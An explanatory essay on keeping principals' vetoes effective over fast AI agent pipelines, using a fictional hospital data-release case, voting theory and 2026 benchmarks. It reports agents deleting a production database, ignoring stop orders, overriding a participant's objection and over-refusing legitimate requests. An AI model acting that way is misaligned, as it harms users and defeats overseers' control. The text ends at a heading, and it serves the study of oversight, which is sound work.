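# How several principals can keep a working veto over a fast AI pipeline

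## Principals, vetoes and automated pipelines

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that plans steps towards a given goal and carries them out through other software. A principal is a person, group or organisation that an AI system acts for and answers to. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which describes a protocol for agents with different owners, uses the word in much the same way. Many agents have a single principal, but others serve several at once. A purchasing agent, for example, may answer both to the department that wants the goods and to the finance office that pays for them.

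A principal may hold a veto, the right to stop an action even if the other principals want it. Vetoes come from institutions that work slowly. The president of the United States, for example, has ten days, not counting Sundays, to return a bill to Congress. An automated system can go from a request to a finished action in seconds, so a principal may formally hold a veto over it but have no time to use it.

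An AI pipeline is a chain of steps in which each step automatically receives the output of the one before. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building enforceable limits into AI agents, lists the pipeline among the standard layouts for multi-agent systems and notes that agents in the middle of the chain may lack the principal's full intent. People also check on such systems rarely. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly as one that acts far more often than humans oversee it. Someone who wants to stop a particular action therefore has to catch it between those checks.

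### A shared agent for health data

In a fictional case, three hospitals and a patients' panel share an AI agent that releases health data to researchers, and each of these four principals may refuse any release. Researchers send 200 requests a day. A full review takes 15 minutes and checks who is asking, for which records, for what purpose, and how easily somebody could identify the patients. Each principal has one reviewer working eight hours a day, which is enough for 32 full reviews.

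Each principal answers a request after two hours on average, independently of the other three. The waits follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of having no answer after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/2). Half of the answers arrive within about 83 minutes, and roughly one in seven takes more than four hours. The two-hour average excludes any backlog. These figures, like the hospitals, are invented for illustration.

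Researchers can either use released records inside a secure research environment, which is a closed computing platform, or download them as a file. The principals can later withdraw access to the platform, but nobody can withdraw a downloaded file.

### Votes, instructions and complaints

A principal with a veto closely resembles what political scientists call a veto player. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The patients' panel can therefore block a release of records but cannot order one. A collective actor counts as one player even when it decides by majority vote, so a four-to-three vote by the panel against a release is still a single refusal that binds the hospitals.

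Tsebelis's definition requires each principal's agreement, whereas the one given above requires only that no principal refuses. The two give different results when a principal stays silent. A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council that abstains or stays away does not veto a decision, but the same silence would block it under a rule that required agreement. Any system of vetoes has to specify which rule it follows.

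In a majority vote among the four principals, the panel's objection would lose three to one, but a veto lets the panel block the decision alone. A large enough majority can override some vetoes, as when two thirds of both houses of Congress override the president's, but the four principals here have no override.

The difference from an instruction is easier to see in a formula. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an agent with several users as choosing, from a set of permitted actions, the action *a* with the highest value of

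Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*),

where *Uᵢ* is the worth of the action to user *i* and *wᵢ* is the priority of that user. Suppose a release is worth +1 to each hospital and −2 to the panel, all with equal weight, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The sum is +1 and the release goes ahead. If the panel's objection enters the formula only as a preference, or as one instruction among four, enough benefit to the others will outweigh it. A veto belongs in the other part of the formula, the set of permitted actions. Once the panel refuses, the release drops out of that set and no gain to the hospitals can bring it back.

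A right to complain afterwards is weaker still. Auditors can establish who released which records and on whose authority, and a court may award damages. But *SARC* notes that an audit after the event can only document a violation, not prevent it, so it does little for a panel that wanted the records withheld.

### The commit point and the veto window

The commit point is the moment after which people can no longer stop an action and can only reverse it or compensate for it. The veto window is the time between a principal being told of an action and the action taking effect. If the agent spends an hour preparing a release but alerts the hospitals only as the file goes out, the window is zero.

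Both forms of release in the hospital case have a commit point, but they differ in what the hospitals can do afterward. Once a researcher's account in the secure environment is open, the hospitals can still close it, although she will remember what she has read. Once the file is on her own machine, they can only ask her to delete it.

Something like this happened at UK Biobank, a British research resource that holds health data on volunteers. In April 2026 it found its participants' data, stripped of names and other direct identifiers, offered on a Chinese consumer marketplace. The reports describe a breach of contract by researchers, with no shared AI agent or veto, but the clean-up involved both forms of release. Rory Collins, the chief executive, told participants that the organisation had suspended all access to its research platform, which it could do by its own decision.

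Files already outside the platform were harder to control. According to the oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026), approved researchers had been downloading data to their own systems since 2012, and the platform became the default only in mid-2024. Even then, researchers could export their results, and no check screened those exports for participants' records. The committee recommended removing the downloaded datasets "as far as possible", with confirmations of deletion and audits of those confirmations. Moran (2026), in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*, likewise reported that the organisation would seek assurances that researchers had deleted data from local servers, which gives it much less control than the power to close an account.

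Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the problem cross-boundary irreversibility in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute. Once data has crossed from one organisation to another, the sender cannot undo the transfer alone, and recourse "runs at human or legal speed". A veto over downloads therefore has to work before the commit point. Access inside the secure environment leaves some room for error.

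### Formal and effective vetoes

A principal has a formal veto if a contract, charter or law grants one. A veto is effective if its holder can notice an action, understand it and refuse it before it takes effect. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) drew a similar distinction earlier in economics, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. It also modelled how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

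In the model a superior and a subordinate both look into a set of possible projects. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability *p*, and a higher *p* costs her more effort. The subordinate finds out with probability *q*. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If she is not, she accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which on average brings her only *αB*, where *α* (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is

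*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB*.

As *p* falls towards zero, the first term disappears. The rest depends on the subordinate's diligence and on how closely his interests match the principal's, although her right to overrule him is unchanged. With no information of her own, she would probably choose something worse than he proposes, so her best move is to rubber-stamp his proposal. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates. They also mention company directors and outside members of thesis juries who wait for the finished document and then have little choice but to accept it.

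The fit with a veto is imperfect, because a reviewer can refuse a request without reading it. In the hospital case, a principal could fully review 32 requests a day and refuse the other 168 unread. It would keep its full veto, but the research would mostly stop, and the other three principals would soon look for a way to bypass it.

What an effective veto needs, then, is a way for the reviewer to be both informed and in time. Two general accounts of human oversight help to spell this out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) asks that the overseer have the causal power to avert a risk, know when and how to use it, and have the self-control and the intention to do so. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the task more finely, into having the right information, detecting what is relevant in it, interpreting it correctly, being able to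 act, and having a workable intervention to hand. Applied to a veto, these conditions come down to five needs:

- Notice. The request reaches the reviewer before the commit point, in a form she will spot among the day's other messages.
- Understanding. She can tell what the release would do. A harmless-looking table may identify patients once a researcher combines it with another dataset, and the request alone may not reveal that.
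- Time. The wait before she opens the request, the review itself and the delay before her refusal reaches the software all have to fit inside the veto window. If the window is ten minutes, even a reviewer with an empty desk cannot finish a 15-minute review.
- Authority. She can refuse on her own, without first finding a superior.
- A channel that really stops the action. Her refusal blocks the release in the software. An email to a colleague who may or may not act on it is a weaker thing.

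The five needs leave out the reviewer's will, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* rightly includes. A reviewer who has all five can still fail because of approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many requests. The list also rests more on conceptual work than on measurement. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control, and found that it exposed gaps in the arrangements, but this does not show how often an overseer who meets every condition stops a harmful action. Still, a veto usually fails when one of the five is missing. For example, a refusal that arrives after the download is too late, however well the reviewer understood the request.

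A merely formal veto can also leave its holder worse off than having no veto. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A hospital in that position takes the blame for releases it had no real chance to stop.

### Several principals or several reviewers

No one has authority over all four principals, which makes them different from a review team inside one company. If a single company owned all the data and employed the four reviewers, its chief executive could overrule any of them, shorten the review or switch the agent off. Qian and colleagues point out that when there is only one principal, a dispute can always go up to that principal, who settles it by order. Independent principals can instead agree with one another, follow a policy they accepted in advance, or turn to an arbiter they have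 all recognised. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction between singular governance, where one organisation has reach over the whole system, and federated governance, where each participant gives up that reach in return for shared rules.

Having several principals also increases each reviewer's workload. Two hundred requests at 15 minutes each take 50 hours to review. Four employees of one company could split the requests and spend 12.5 hours each, which is 4.5 hours more than an eight-hour day. Four principals would each need the full 50 hours, because a hospital's approval doesn't show whether the patients' panel would refuse.

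Software has to reflect this difference. *SARC* distinguishes "all-of" authority, where every relevant principal must authorise an action, from "any-of" authority, where one qualified principal is enough, as when any senior clinician can authorise an emergency exception. Vetoes require the all-of rule, which the framework makes the default, so designers have to declare any exception openly. It would be easy to make any-of the default by mistake. A tool written for a review team, where the first available reviewer clears a request, would treat one hospital's approval as sufficient, and the other three principals would lose their vetoes without anyone intending it.

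Independence can also make each principal read less carefully. One refusal protects all four, so each has some reason to leave the reading to the others. Aghion and Tirole note that when several principals share the benefits of an intervention, each gains less from intervening. In the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues worked through, even with two formally designated overseers, there was a risk that neither would take responsibility.

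Before the agent arrived, a data manager in the fictional case handled every request by hand. She sent a form to each hospital and to the panel, waited for four signatures, and then copied the records. Nobody thought of this slow process as a safeguard, but it gave the principals notice of each request and days to read it. No records were released without all four signatures, and anyone who had second thoughts could phone the data manager before she copied them. Some of the delay, such as forms sitting in trays over the weekend, protected no one. The agent removed the useful delay along with the useless. Which parts of the old process protected the vetoes, and can the four principals keep them without the slowness?

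## What a refusal means to an agent that serves several principals

When the data manager still ran the process, a hospital's refusal to sign was final. An agent needs an explicit rule for how a refusal affects its choice. It can count the refusal in a weighted sum of the principals' interests, or treat it as a constraint on what it may do. Only the constraint amounts to a veto, but it has drawbacks too.

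### Refusal as evidence, refusal as a limit

The weighted sum appears in its simplest form in the assistance game, a model in which a machine works for a person and learns what she wants from her behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. Each person has a private payoff, which the machine does not know at first. It gets clues from everybody's behaviour, then tries to maximise the sum of the payoffs, with every weight equal to one.

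In such a game, a refusal is evidence about what the refusing principal wants. Suppose the hospitals' agent estimates that releasing certain records is worth +5 to each of the three hospitals and −1 to the patients' panel. The panel refuses. The agent infers that the panel minds more than it had estimated and changes the −1 to −8, which is the correct value. The total is still positive (5 + 5 + 5 − 8 = +7), so the agent overrules the panel and sends the records. This could hardly happen in the off-switch game, a related model of an agent that a person may stop, because that game has no other principals whose gains could outweigh her refusal.

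Under a constraint, the same refusal would have stopped the release.

If the designers gave the panel a large weight in the sum instead of a veto, the panel could block releases, but it could also force them through, because the weight applies to its gains as well as its losses. The weight would have to exceed 15/8, or about 1.9, to block this release, and 150 to block one worth −0.1 to the panel. With a weight of 151, the panel could push through a release worth +0.1 to itself and −5 to each hospital, since 15.1 − 15 is above zero. The panel would then control the agent, although its charter gave it only the right to refuse releases.

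Weighted sums still have a respectable argument behind them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) bases its use of them on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a group's preferences meet the usual conditions for rational choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But the theorem is about how to rank the actions open to the agent and doesn't address who may veto one, so an agent can respect every veto and still use a sum to choose among the actions that remain.

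### The holdout problem

A second release is again worth +5 to each hospital, but the panel loses only 0.1, perhaps because it has to answer a few letters from patients. The sum is +14.9, and almost any way of weighing the parties' interests would favour the release. If the panel refuses, the constraint still blocks the release.

Someone whose consent the others need can refuse a deal that barely affects her, or demand a lot in return for agreeing to it. Economists call this the holdout problem. Any payment from the hospitals to the panel between 0.1 and 15 would leave all four principals at least as well off as they would be with no release, so the panel could ask for 12. The hospitals hold vetoes too, and each could threaten to refuse unless it gets a bigger share. If every principal insists on a net gain of 4, the demands add up to 16, which is more than the 14.9 available, and the release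 never happens. A hospital might also hold out for something other than money, such as authorship of the resulting papers.

The agent cannot detect a holdout from the refusal alone, because a loss of 8 and a loss of 0.1 produce the same "no". It could ask the panel for reasons, but a rule that lets the agent set aside weak reasons turns the veto back into one input among four. A veto is valuable to the panel largely because the panel does not have to prove its loss to the hospitals.

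De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) argue that weighted scoring lets enough support offset any objection, while a hard veto for every evaluator routinely ends in deadlock. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, they tested a compromise in which some objections could not be outweighed by any amount of support. Six language-model evaluators, each with its own concern, judged six designs for a distributed computing protocol, all of which already met the formal requirements. The procedure accepted two of the six designs, and three after one revision. This single run on six proposals shows that such a procedure can work, but it is too small to measure how much deadlock the procedure avoids.

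Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a different middle way, in which the system maximises the sum but only among choices that keep every person above a welfare floor. With a floor of −1, the hospitals' agent would have to drop the release that lowers the panel's welfare by 8 but could go ahead with the one that lowers it by 0.1. This is mathematically equivalent to maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor, and only as much as they need. When they tested the method on 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot responses, maximising the plain sum left some people worse off than a model that chose at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and lowered it further as they tightened. The loss came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

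That looks like the holdout problem in real data, although nobody in the data was bargaining. Floors would deal with the pettiest refusals. But somebody would have to measure the losses, and the panel would be protected only to the extent that it or the agent could show that a release causes a loss greater than 1.

### Honest and strategic refusals

The principals also have reason to distort the figures that go into the sum. Qian and colleagues list incentives to misreport among the features that distinguish systems with several principals. A panel that knows the agent adds up reported values can report −16 instead of −8, which turns the total from +7 to −1, and the hospitals can respond by reporting +50 each.

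A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) shows how hard this is to prevent. A procedure that turns people's choices into an outcome without using chance can give each person one choice that serves her best, whatever the others do, in only two cases. Either one person dictates the outcome, or the procedure has no more than two possible outcomes.

The exception for two outcomes matters a great deal for vetoes. If the only question is whether to release a given file, each principal does best to refuse when she prefers no release and otherwise to let it through. She gains nothing by blocking a release she wants, and she cannot exaggerate her objection, because every refusal counts the same. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove something similar for a long series of yes-or-no questions, assuming that people's preferences have a simple additive form. Nobody gains by misstating her preferences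 if a separate vote settles each question and an extra vote for an answer never counts against it, and a veto on each request meets both conditions.

When a request can end in something other than approval or refusal, a principal can do better by answering dishonestly. Suppose the agent responds to a refused download by offering access in the secure environment. A panel that would accept the download but prefers secure access then does best to refuse. The same happens when principals link requests, so that the panel blocks a harmless release to win a concession later. Deciding each request separately leaves less room for this than letting the principals bargain over a batch, but it also rules out some deals that would have suited everyone.

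A follow-up paper, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), looks for another way around Gibbard's theorem, which the same researchers had earlier brought into assistance games. It first shows how easy manipulation is. In its setting, a machine watches several people do a task, infers what they value from the pooled demonstrations, and then acts for the group. An algorithm can quickly compute the misleading demonstration that helps one person most, which amounts to acting as though she likes or dislikes something more than she really does. In a small simulated grid world, one person's misleading path pulled the machine towards her own goals.

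Their remedy is to make the demonstration real work, from which the person receives *β* times her ordinary payoff, in addition to whatever the machine later brings her. A misleading demonstration is then bad work, which reduces that payoff. If payoffs are whole numbers no larger than *M*, and *β* is greater than *M*, demonstrating honestly is her best strategy under every procedure. Smaller values of *β* also help. In a vote by three people on three options, the share of possible preferences that create an incentive to manipulate falls from a third when *β* is 0 to a ninth when it is 1.

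This fits the hospital case badly, because a reviewer who refuses a release is not giving up paid work and so loses almost nothing by a false refusal. The principals could change that, for instance by allowing each of them only ten refusals a day, but a panel that had used all ten could not veto the next harmful request.

### What unanimity costs and what it protects

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding book of public choice economics by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, compares voting rules by two kinds of cost that a group member can expect. External costs are the harm that others do to her through decisions she opposed. They fall as the rule requires wider agreement and reach zero at unanimity, where she can block anything that hurts her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as the rule requires more approvals, most steeply near unanimity,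 where every member's approval becomes indispensable and anyone can hold out. The best rule minimizes the total.

Invented figures for the four principals show how the answer depends on the harm at stake:

| Approvals required | Decision cost | External cost (secure access) | Total | External cost (download) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
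| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

For secure access, where the principals can still close an account, requiring three approvals costs least. For downloads, which nobody can take back, the harm is twice as large, so unanimity costs least. The zeros in the bottom row assume that vetoes are effective. If the panel's reviewer has no time to read the requests, harmful releases get past her even under unanimity, and the panel still bears the decision costs.

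The calculation also assumes that everyone stays in the group, but some parties will not join without a veto. According to an article from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE), the five victorious powers of the Second World War would join the United Nations only if they had one. The patients' panel might likewise withhold its patients' records from a shared agent that could outvote it. However, unanimity can block good decisions by mistake, and other arrangements also protect a minority. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) argues for majority rule combined with veto power instead.

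Tsebelis, the political scientist who defined the veto player, studied which changes remain possible when several parties can block them. Adding a veto player never enlarges that set, and how much the set shrinks depends on the new player's preferences.

For example, the detail of the released data might be scored from 0 to 10, with current practice at 2. Each principal accepts any level closer to its ideal than 2 is. Three hospitals with ideals of 6, 7 and 8 all accept anything from 2 to 10. The panel's ideal is 3, so it accepts nothing above 4, and the four principals can agree only on levels between 2 and 4. A fifth principal with an ideal of 5 would accept anything up to 8, so adding it would change nothing. A fifth principal with an ideal of 1 would refuse every increase, and current practice would stay as it is.

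A veto preserves whatever is already in place, whether or not that is safe. Suppose the panel wants to close a researcher's account after a leak. If any principal may veto closing an account, a single hospital can keep it open. The same rule protects patients when the panel is deciding whether to grant access, but here it puts them at risk. So for each kind of action, the principals have to agree on which outcome stands when one of them refuses.

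### Rationing vetoes among several options

All four principals can hold an unlimited veto because one outcome, no release, is beyond anybody's veto. When every option is open to exclusion, the group has to ration its vetoes or risk having nothing left. The economist Hervé Moulin worked out the ration in 1981. He measured a group's veto power by the number of options it can exclude whatever everybody else wants. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the formula. With *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *s* voters can exclude

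*v*(*s*) = ⌈*ms*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. The result is the largest whole number below *ms*/*n*, so a quarter of the voters can exclude just under a quarter of the options.

Moulin showed that if a rule treats voters alike and always leaves at least one option, it cannot guarantee a group of *s* out of *n* voters the power to exclude more than *s*/*n* of the options. For example, if there were five options and each of four voters could exclude two, together they could exclude all five. The same arithmetic holds for larger groups. If the voters are divided into equal groups of *s*, and each group can exclude more than *s*/*n* of the options, the groups together can exclude every option.

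An example from Ianovski and Kondratev, relabelled for the hospital case, illustrates the rule. The principals choose among five ways of answering a request. Synthetic data means artificial records that imitate real ones.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Secure access | Download | Summary tables | Synthetic data | No release |
| Hospital B | Download | Secure access | Summary tables | Synthetic data | No release |
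| Hospital C | Synthetic data | Download | Secure access | Summary tables | No release |
| Panel | No release | Summary tables | Synthetic data | Secure access | Download |

With four voters and five options, one voter can exclude one option, two together can exclude two, and three together can exclude three. The panel excludes the download. Any hospital can exclude "no release". Hospitals A and B both prefer three other options to synthetic data, so together they can exclude it along with "no release". All three hospitals rank summary tables below both the download and secure access, so together they can exclude the tables too, which leaves only secure access.

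Secure access is a reasonable compromise, but the panel has given up a lot to get it. Under its charter, the panel could keep the records in the hospitals, whereas here a single hospital can veto that outcome. The panel's remaining power is also fragile, because if a fifth principal joins, the formula gives each one ⌈5/5⌉ − 1 = 0 exclusions. In Ianovski and Kondratev's version of the newcomer's preferences, the download then returns to the list and only "no release" stays excluded. A single principal out of four also has no veto on a yes-or-no question, since ⌈2/4⌉ − 1 = 0.

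A small increase in veto power can rule out every option. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives an example in which one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Each voter excludes her own last choice. Under Moulin's rule, *b* remains because no option is better for both voters. A stronger rule lets the pair exclude *b* if each of them prefers something to it, even if they prefer different things, and then no option is left.

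Voters can also fail to coordinate their vetoes. In *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, Kirneva and Núñez (2021) designed procedures to prevent this. Everyone submits a list of vetoes at the same time, and a random draw determines the winner from the options nobody vetoed.

### Veto budgets

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) turns Moulin's ration into a game with money. Every voter gets an equal budget and spreads it over the options she wants to exclude. An option is excluded once the voters' combined spending on it covers its price. With *m* options priced at 1 each, each of *n* voters has slightly less than *m*/*n* to spend. Four principals facing five options have just under 1.25 each, so any one of them can exclude an option alone and put the rest towards a joint exclusion. Together they have just under 5, so they can never exclude every option.

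Voters in this scheme also state which options they find acceptable, and nobody may help block an option she has accepted. A group can block an option that none of its members accepts if the share of options they all prefer to it exceeds 1 − *s*/*n*.

This protects a united minority, but an option that hardly anyone accepts can survive if its opponents disagree about what would be better. Doubling every budget fixes that, since an option then needs at least half of the voters to accept it, but it also doubles the power of very small groups. Dong and colleagues prefer a rule they call the approval-weighted veto core, which measures a group's power as *s* divided by the number of voters who accept the option, instead of by the size of the whole electorate. Objectors therefore gain power as support for the option falls.

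In the table above, the panel objects to secure access. It prefers three of the five options (60 per cent) to secure access, so it needs a power of more than 40 per cent to block it. If all three hospitals accept secure access, the panel's power is 1/3 and the objection fails. If one hospital stops accepting it, even without joining the objection, the panel's power rises to 1/2 and the objection succeeds. Under the ordinary budget, the panel's power would be 1/4 in both cases.

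In the worst case for a group, everyone outside it accepts the option, so a group of *s* voters, up to half the electorate, is guaranteed a power of *s*/(*n* − *s*). Ten voters out of a hundred can exclude about 11 per cent of the options, compared with 10 under equal budgets and 20 under doubled ones. Forty voters can exclude about 67 per cent, compared with 40 and 80. These figures exceed Moulin's limit, so sometimes no option gets the group's consent. That is tolerable for data releases, because the records then stay where they are.

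Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five sets of preferences. A simple majority threshold let through options that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of 319 votes on AI responses to ethical prompts and 37 of 60 votes on priorities for kidney transplants. The ordinary veto budget let through options that most voters rejected in 52 of the AI response votes and all 60 kidney votes. The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake, which is mathematically guaranteed. These results assume that voters report their views truthfully, but voters have as much incentive to exaggerate here as they do under the weighted sum.

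Veto budgets seem best suited to choosing among many versions of a release. They would be a poor replacement for the vetoes the four principals already hold. On a yes-or-no question with three hospitals in favour, the panel's power under the approval-weighted rule is 1/3, but it would need more than 1/2 to block the release, so the records would go out despite its refusal.

### How language models treat conflicting principals

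Each of these rules works only if the agent follows it. A language model typically receives its principals' messages as text, and several 2026 studies examined what models do when those messages conflict.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark with three scenarios. In the instruction scenario, users with authority levels from 1 to 10 send requests that may conflict, and the model must select the valid ones and carry them out. In the access scenario, the model guards sensitive information, such as salaries, over several rounds of conversation. It must serve authorised users and refuse others, some of whom lie about their authority. In the meeting scenario, the model must find a time that suits every required participant, and ask people when they are available if they haven't said. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

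| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Protecting data | Serving authorised users | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The meeting scenario comes closest to a set of equal vetoes, since all required participants count equally and one clash rules out a time. It was the hardest of the three scenarios for the best models. Only GLM-5.3 succeeded in more than three quarters of cases, and its success rate fell from 85.2 to 75.0 per cent when participants disclosed only part of their availability. Some failures were meetings that the model never scheduled, so the scores do not measure how often a model overrode a participant.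 Llama 3 70B, an older model, did so in one conversation, announcing a consensus although a participant had said that the time did not suit her.

The access scenario shows two other weaknesses that would matter for a veto. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting data fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and a veto is weak if repeated requests can overcome it. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely leaked anything but often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer.

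Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, found the same fault in agents that represent one principal against an outsider, for example the seller of a used car against a buyer. Of 13 models, nine did harm in at most a fifth of the tests. Three did harm in more than half, mostly by refusing their own principal's legitimate requests. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind.) The tests involve only one principal, so they cannot show how an agent treats principals of equal standing, but they are a reason not to take frequent refusals as respect for anybody's veto.

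*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines longer chains of command. Its benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks in which numbered tags give each instruction a rank, with up to 12 ranks in one task. One instruction may require two-space indentation in a program and another may require tabs, and the model must follow the higher-ranking one. A model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction and, in the coding tasks, its program works. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent. Human checks of the benchmark suggest that about 80 per cent is attainable.

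The models also reacted to details that should make no difference. When Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the numbers in the tags but kept their order, five of six models switched between pass and fail on at least 8 per cent of the coding tasks. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, whose score on those tasks rose from 15.5 to 60.9 per cent as its reasoning effort went from none to high. Newer models may well do better.

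The part of ManyIH-Bench most relevant to vetoes is its rule for ties, under which the model should follow the later of two conflicting instructions of equal rank. In the hospital case, all four principals have the same rank. If the panel refuses a release at 10:00 and a hospital approves it at 10:05, a model that follows the rule will send the records.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) shows that models tend to choose between conflicting instructions by their order, even when nobody gives them a rule for doing so. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the study's 1,080 scenarios from a guide, and the researchers reviewed them. Each scenario has up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five different styles for the name of a data field. The researchers kept the wording fixed and varied only the order of the instructions, the type of message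 that carried them and the label that named their source. Fourteen models with downloadable weights produced almost 1.9 million replies, which a program scored.

When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63 per cent. Developers usually put their standing rules at the very start of the conversation. When an operator's policy there conflicted with a later message, every Qwen model followed the later message in most cases. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to give such policies priority, mostly followed the policy. The models almost never mentioned dropping an instruction. By a keyword count, at most 3 per cent of replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged.

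The instructions were short and artificial, and the study covers only three families of open models. Still, it describes a plausible way to lose a veto. If the software around the agent pastes the principals' answers into one message, the agent may follow an approval at the top of the list over a refusal further down, and the panel would probably not be told.

Apart from the meeting scenario, these benchmarks mostly measure whether models obey rank, or what they do instead when there is no ranking. A model could score perfectly on rank and still mishandle a veto between equals. A senior party's request overrides a junior party's objection in a ranking, but when everyone holds an equal veto, any one party's refusal prevails, even if three others approve. Yang and colleagues warn that the fixed order of authority in their benchmark is a test setting, not a recommendation for real use.

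A simple, direct test would have three principals approve a release and one refuse. Varying who refuses and where the refusal falls among the four messages gives 16 arrangements. Further versions would make the approvals more numerous, more urgent or more senior in tone. The model should block the release in all of these cases. A matching set of cases without any refusal would identify models that block every release.

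The principals do not need to wait for models to pass such a test, because a veto is a much simpler rule than a weighted sum. An ordinary program outside the model can keep a list of refused releases and block them, regardless of how the model interprets the messages. Yang and colleagues recommend such external checks over reliance on prompts. *SARC* adds that every rule in the checking software should name the principals whose authority it depends on. Otherwise the software may be unable to apply a contract between a hospital and the panel to a release that only the hospital has authorised. But an external check can enforce only the refusals that have reached it, and in a fast pipeline many will arrive too late.

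## How speed and volume weaken a veto

Whether a refusal arrives in time depends on two durations, the veto window, *W*, and the time *T* that the principal needs to answer:

*T* = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit the refusal.

A veto works only if *T* is shorter than *W*. The data manager in the fictional case waited for all four signatures however long they took, so *W* was always long enough. An agent that can check a request and copy the records in seconds doesn't need to wait. The resulting reduction in *W*, the time between proposal and commit point, is called latency compression. *T* stays the same because the reviewers read no faster than before.

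The problem is older than AI agents. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI governance, traces it to a warning in early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, that control fails when a system responds faster than its observer can.

### How often an answer arrives in time

In the hospital case, *T* averages two hours and follows an exponential distribution. The chance that a given principal answers within *W* hours is therefore

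1 − e^(−*W*/2).

The four principals answer independently, so the chance that all of them make it is this figure to the fourth power.

| Veto window | A given principal can answer | All four can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10 hours | 99% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 86% | 56% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 16% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 8% | 0.004% |

Cutting the veto window from 48 hours to ten barely affects the principals' ability to stop a release. If it is cut to two hours, their average answer time, all four can answer in time for only one release in six. At least one of them can still answer in time in 98% of cases, but that doesn't help when the objection comes from one of the others. These figures assume that the agent goes ahead if it hears nothing, a default the principals could change.

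Some agents act far faster than anything in the table. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 reported incidents in which the interaction between people and AI systems broke down. In one of them, a coding agent on a routine task used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains. The token also gave it control of the live systems, and the agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. At the hospitals' answer times, one answer in 800 would arrive within nine seconds.

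In other incidents, a particular step of *T* failed. At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left, so nobody could have noticed in time. In another case, the owner of an email account noticed, understood and decided quickly enough, but the last step failed. She watched an agent delete her messages and used her phone to order it repeatedly to stop, which had no effect. She had to end the process at her computer, and by then she had lost more than 200 emails.

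Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which somebody could see the problem but had no real opportunity to stop it. In 54 of these, the agent was working with high autonomy. The incidents come from public databases, which mostly record what reached the press, so the counts do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Reacting and understanding

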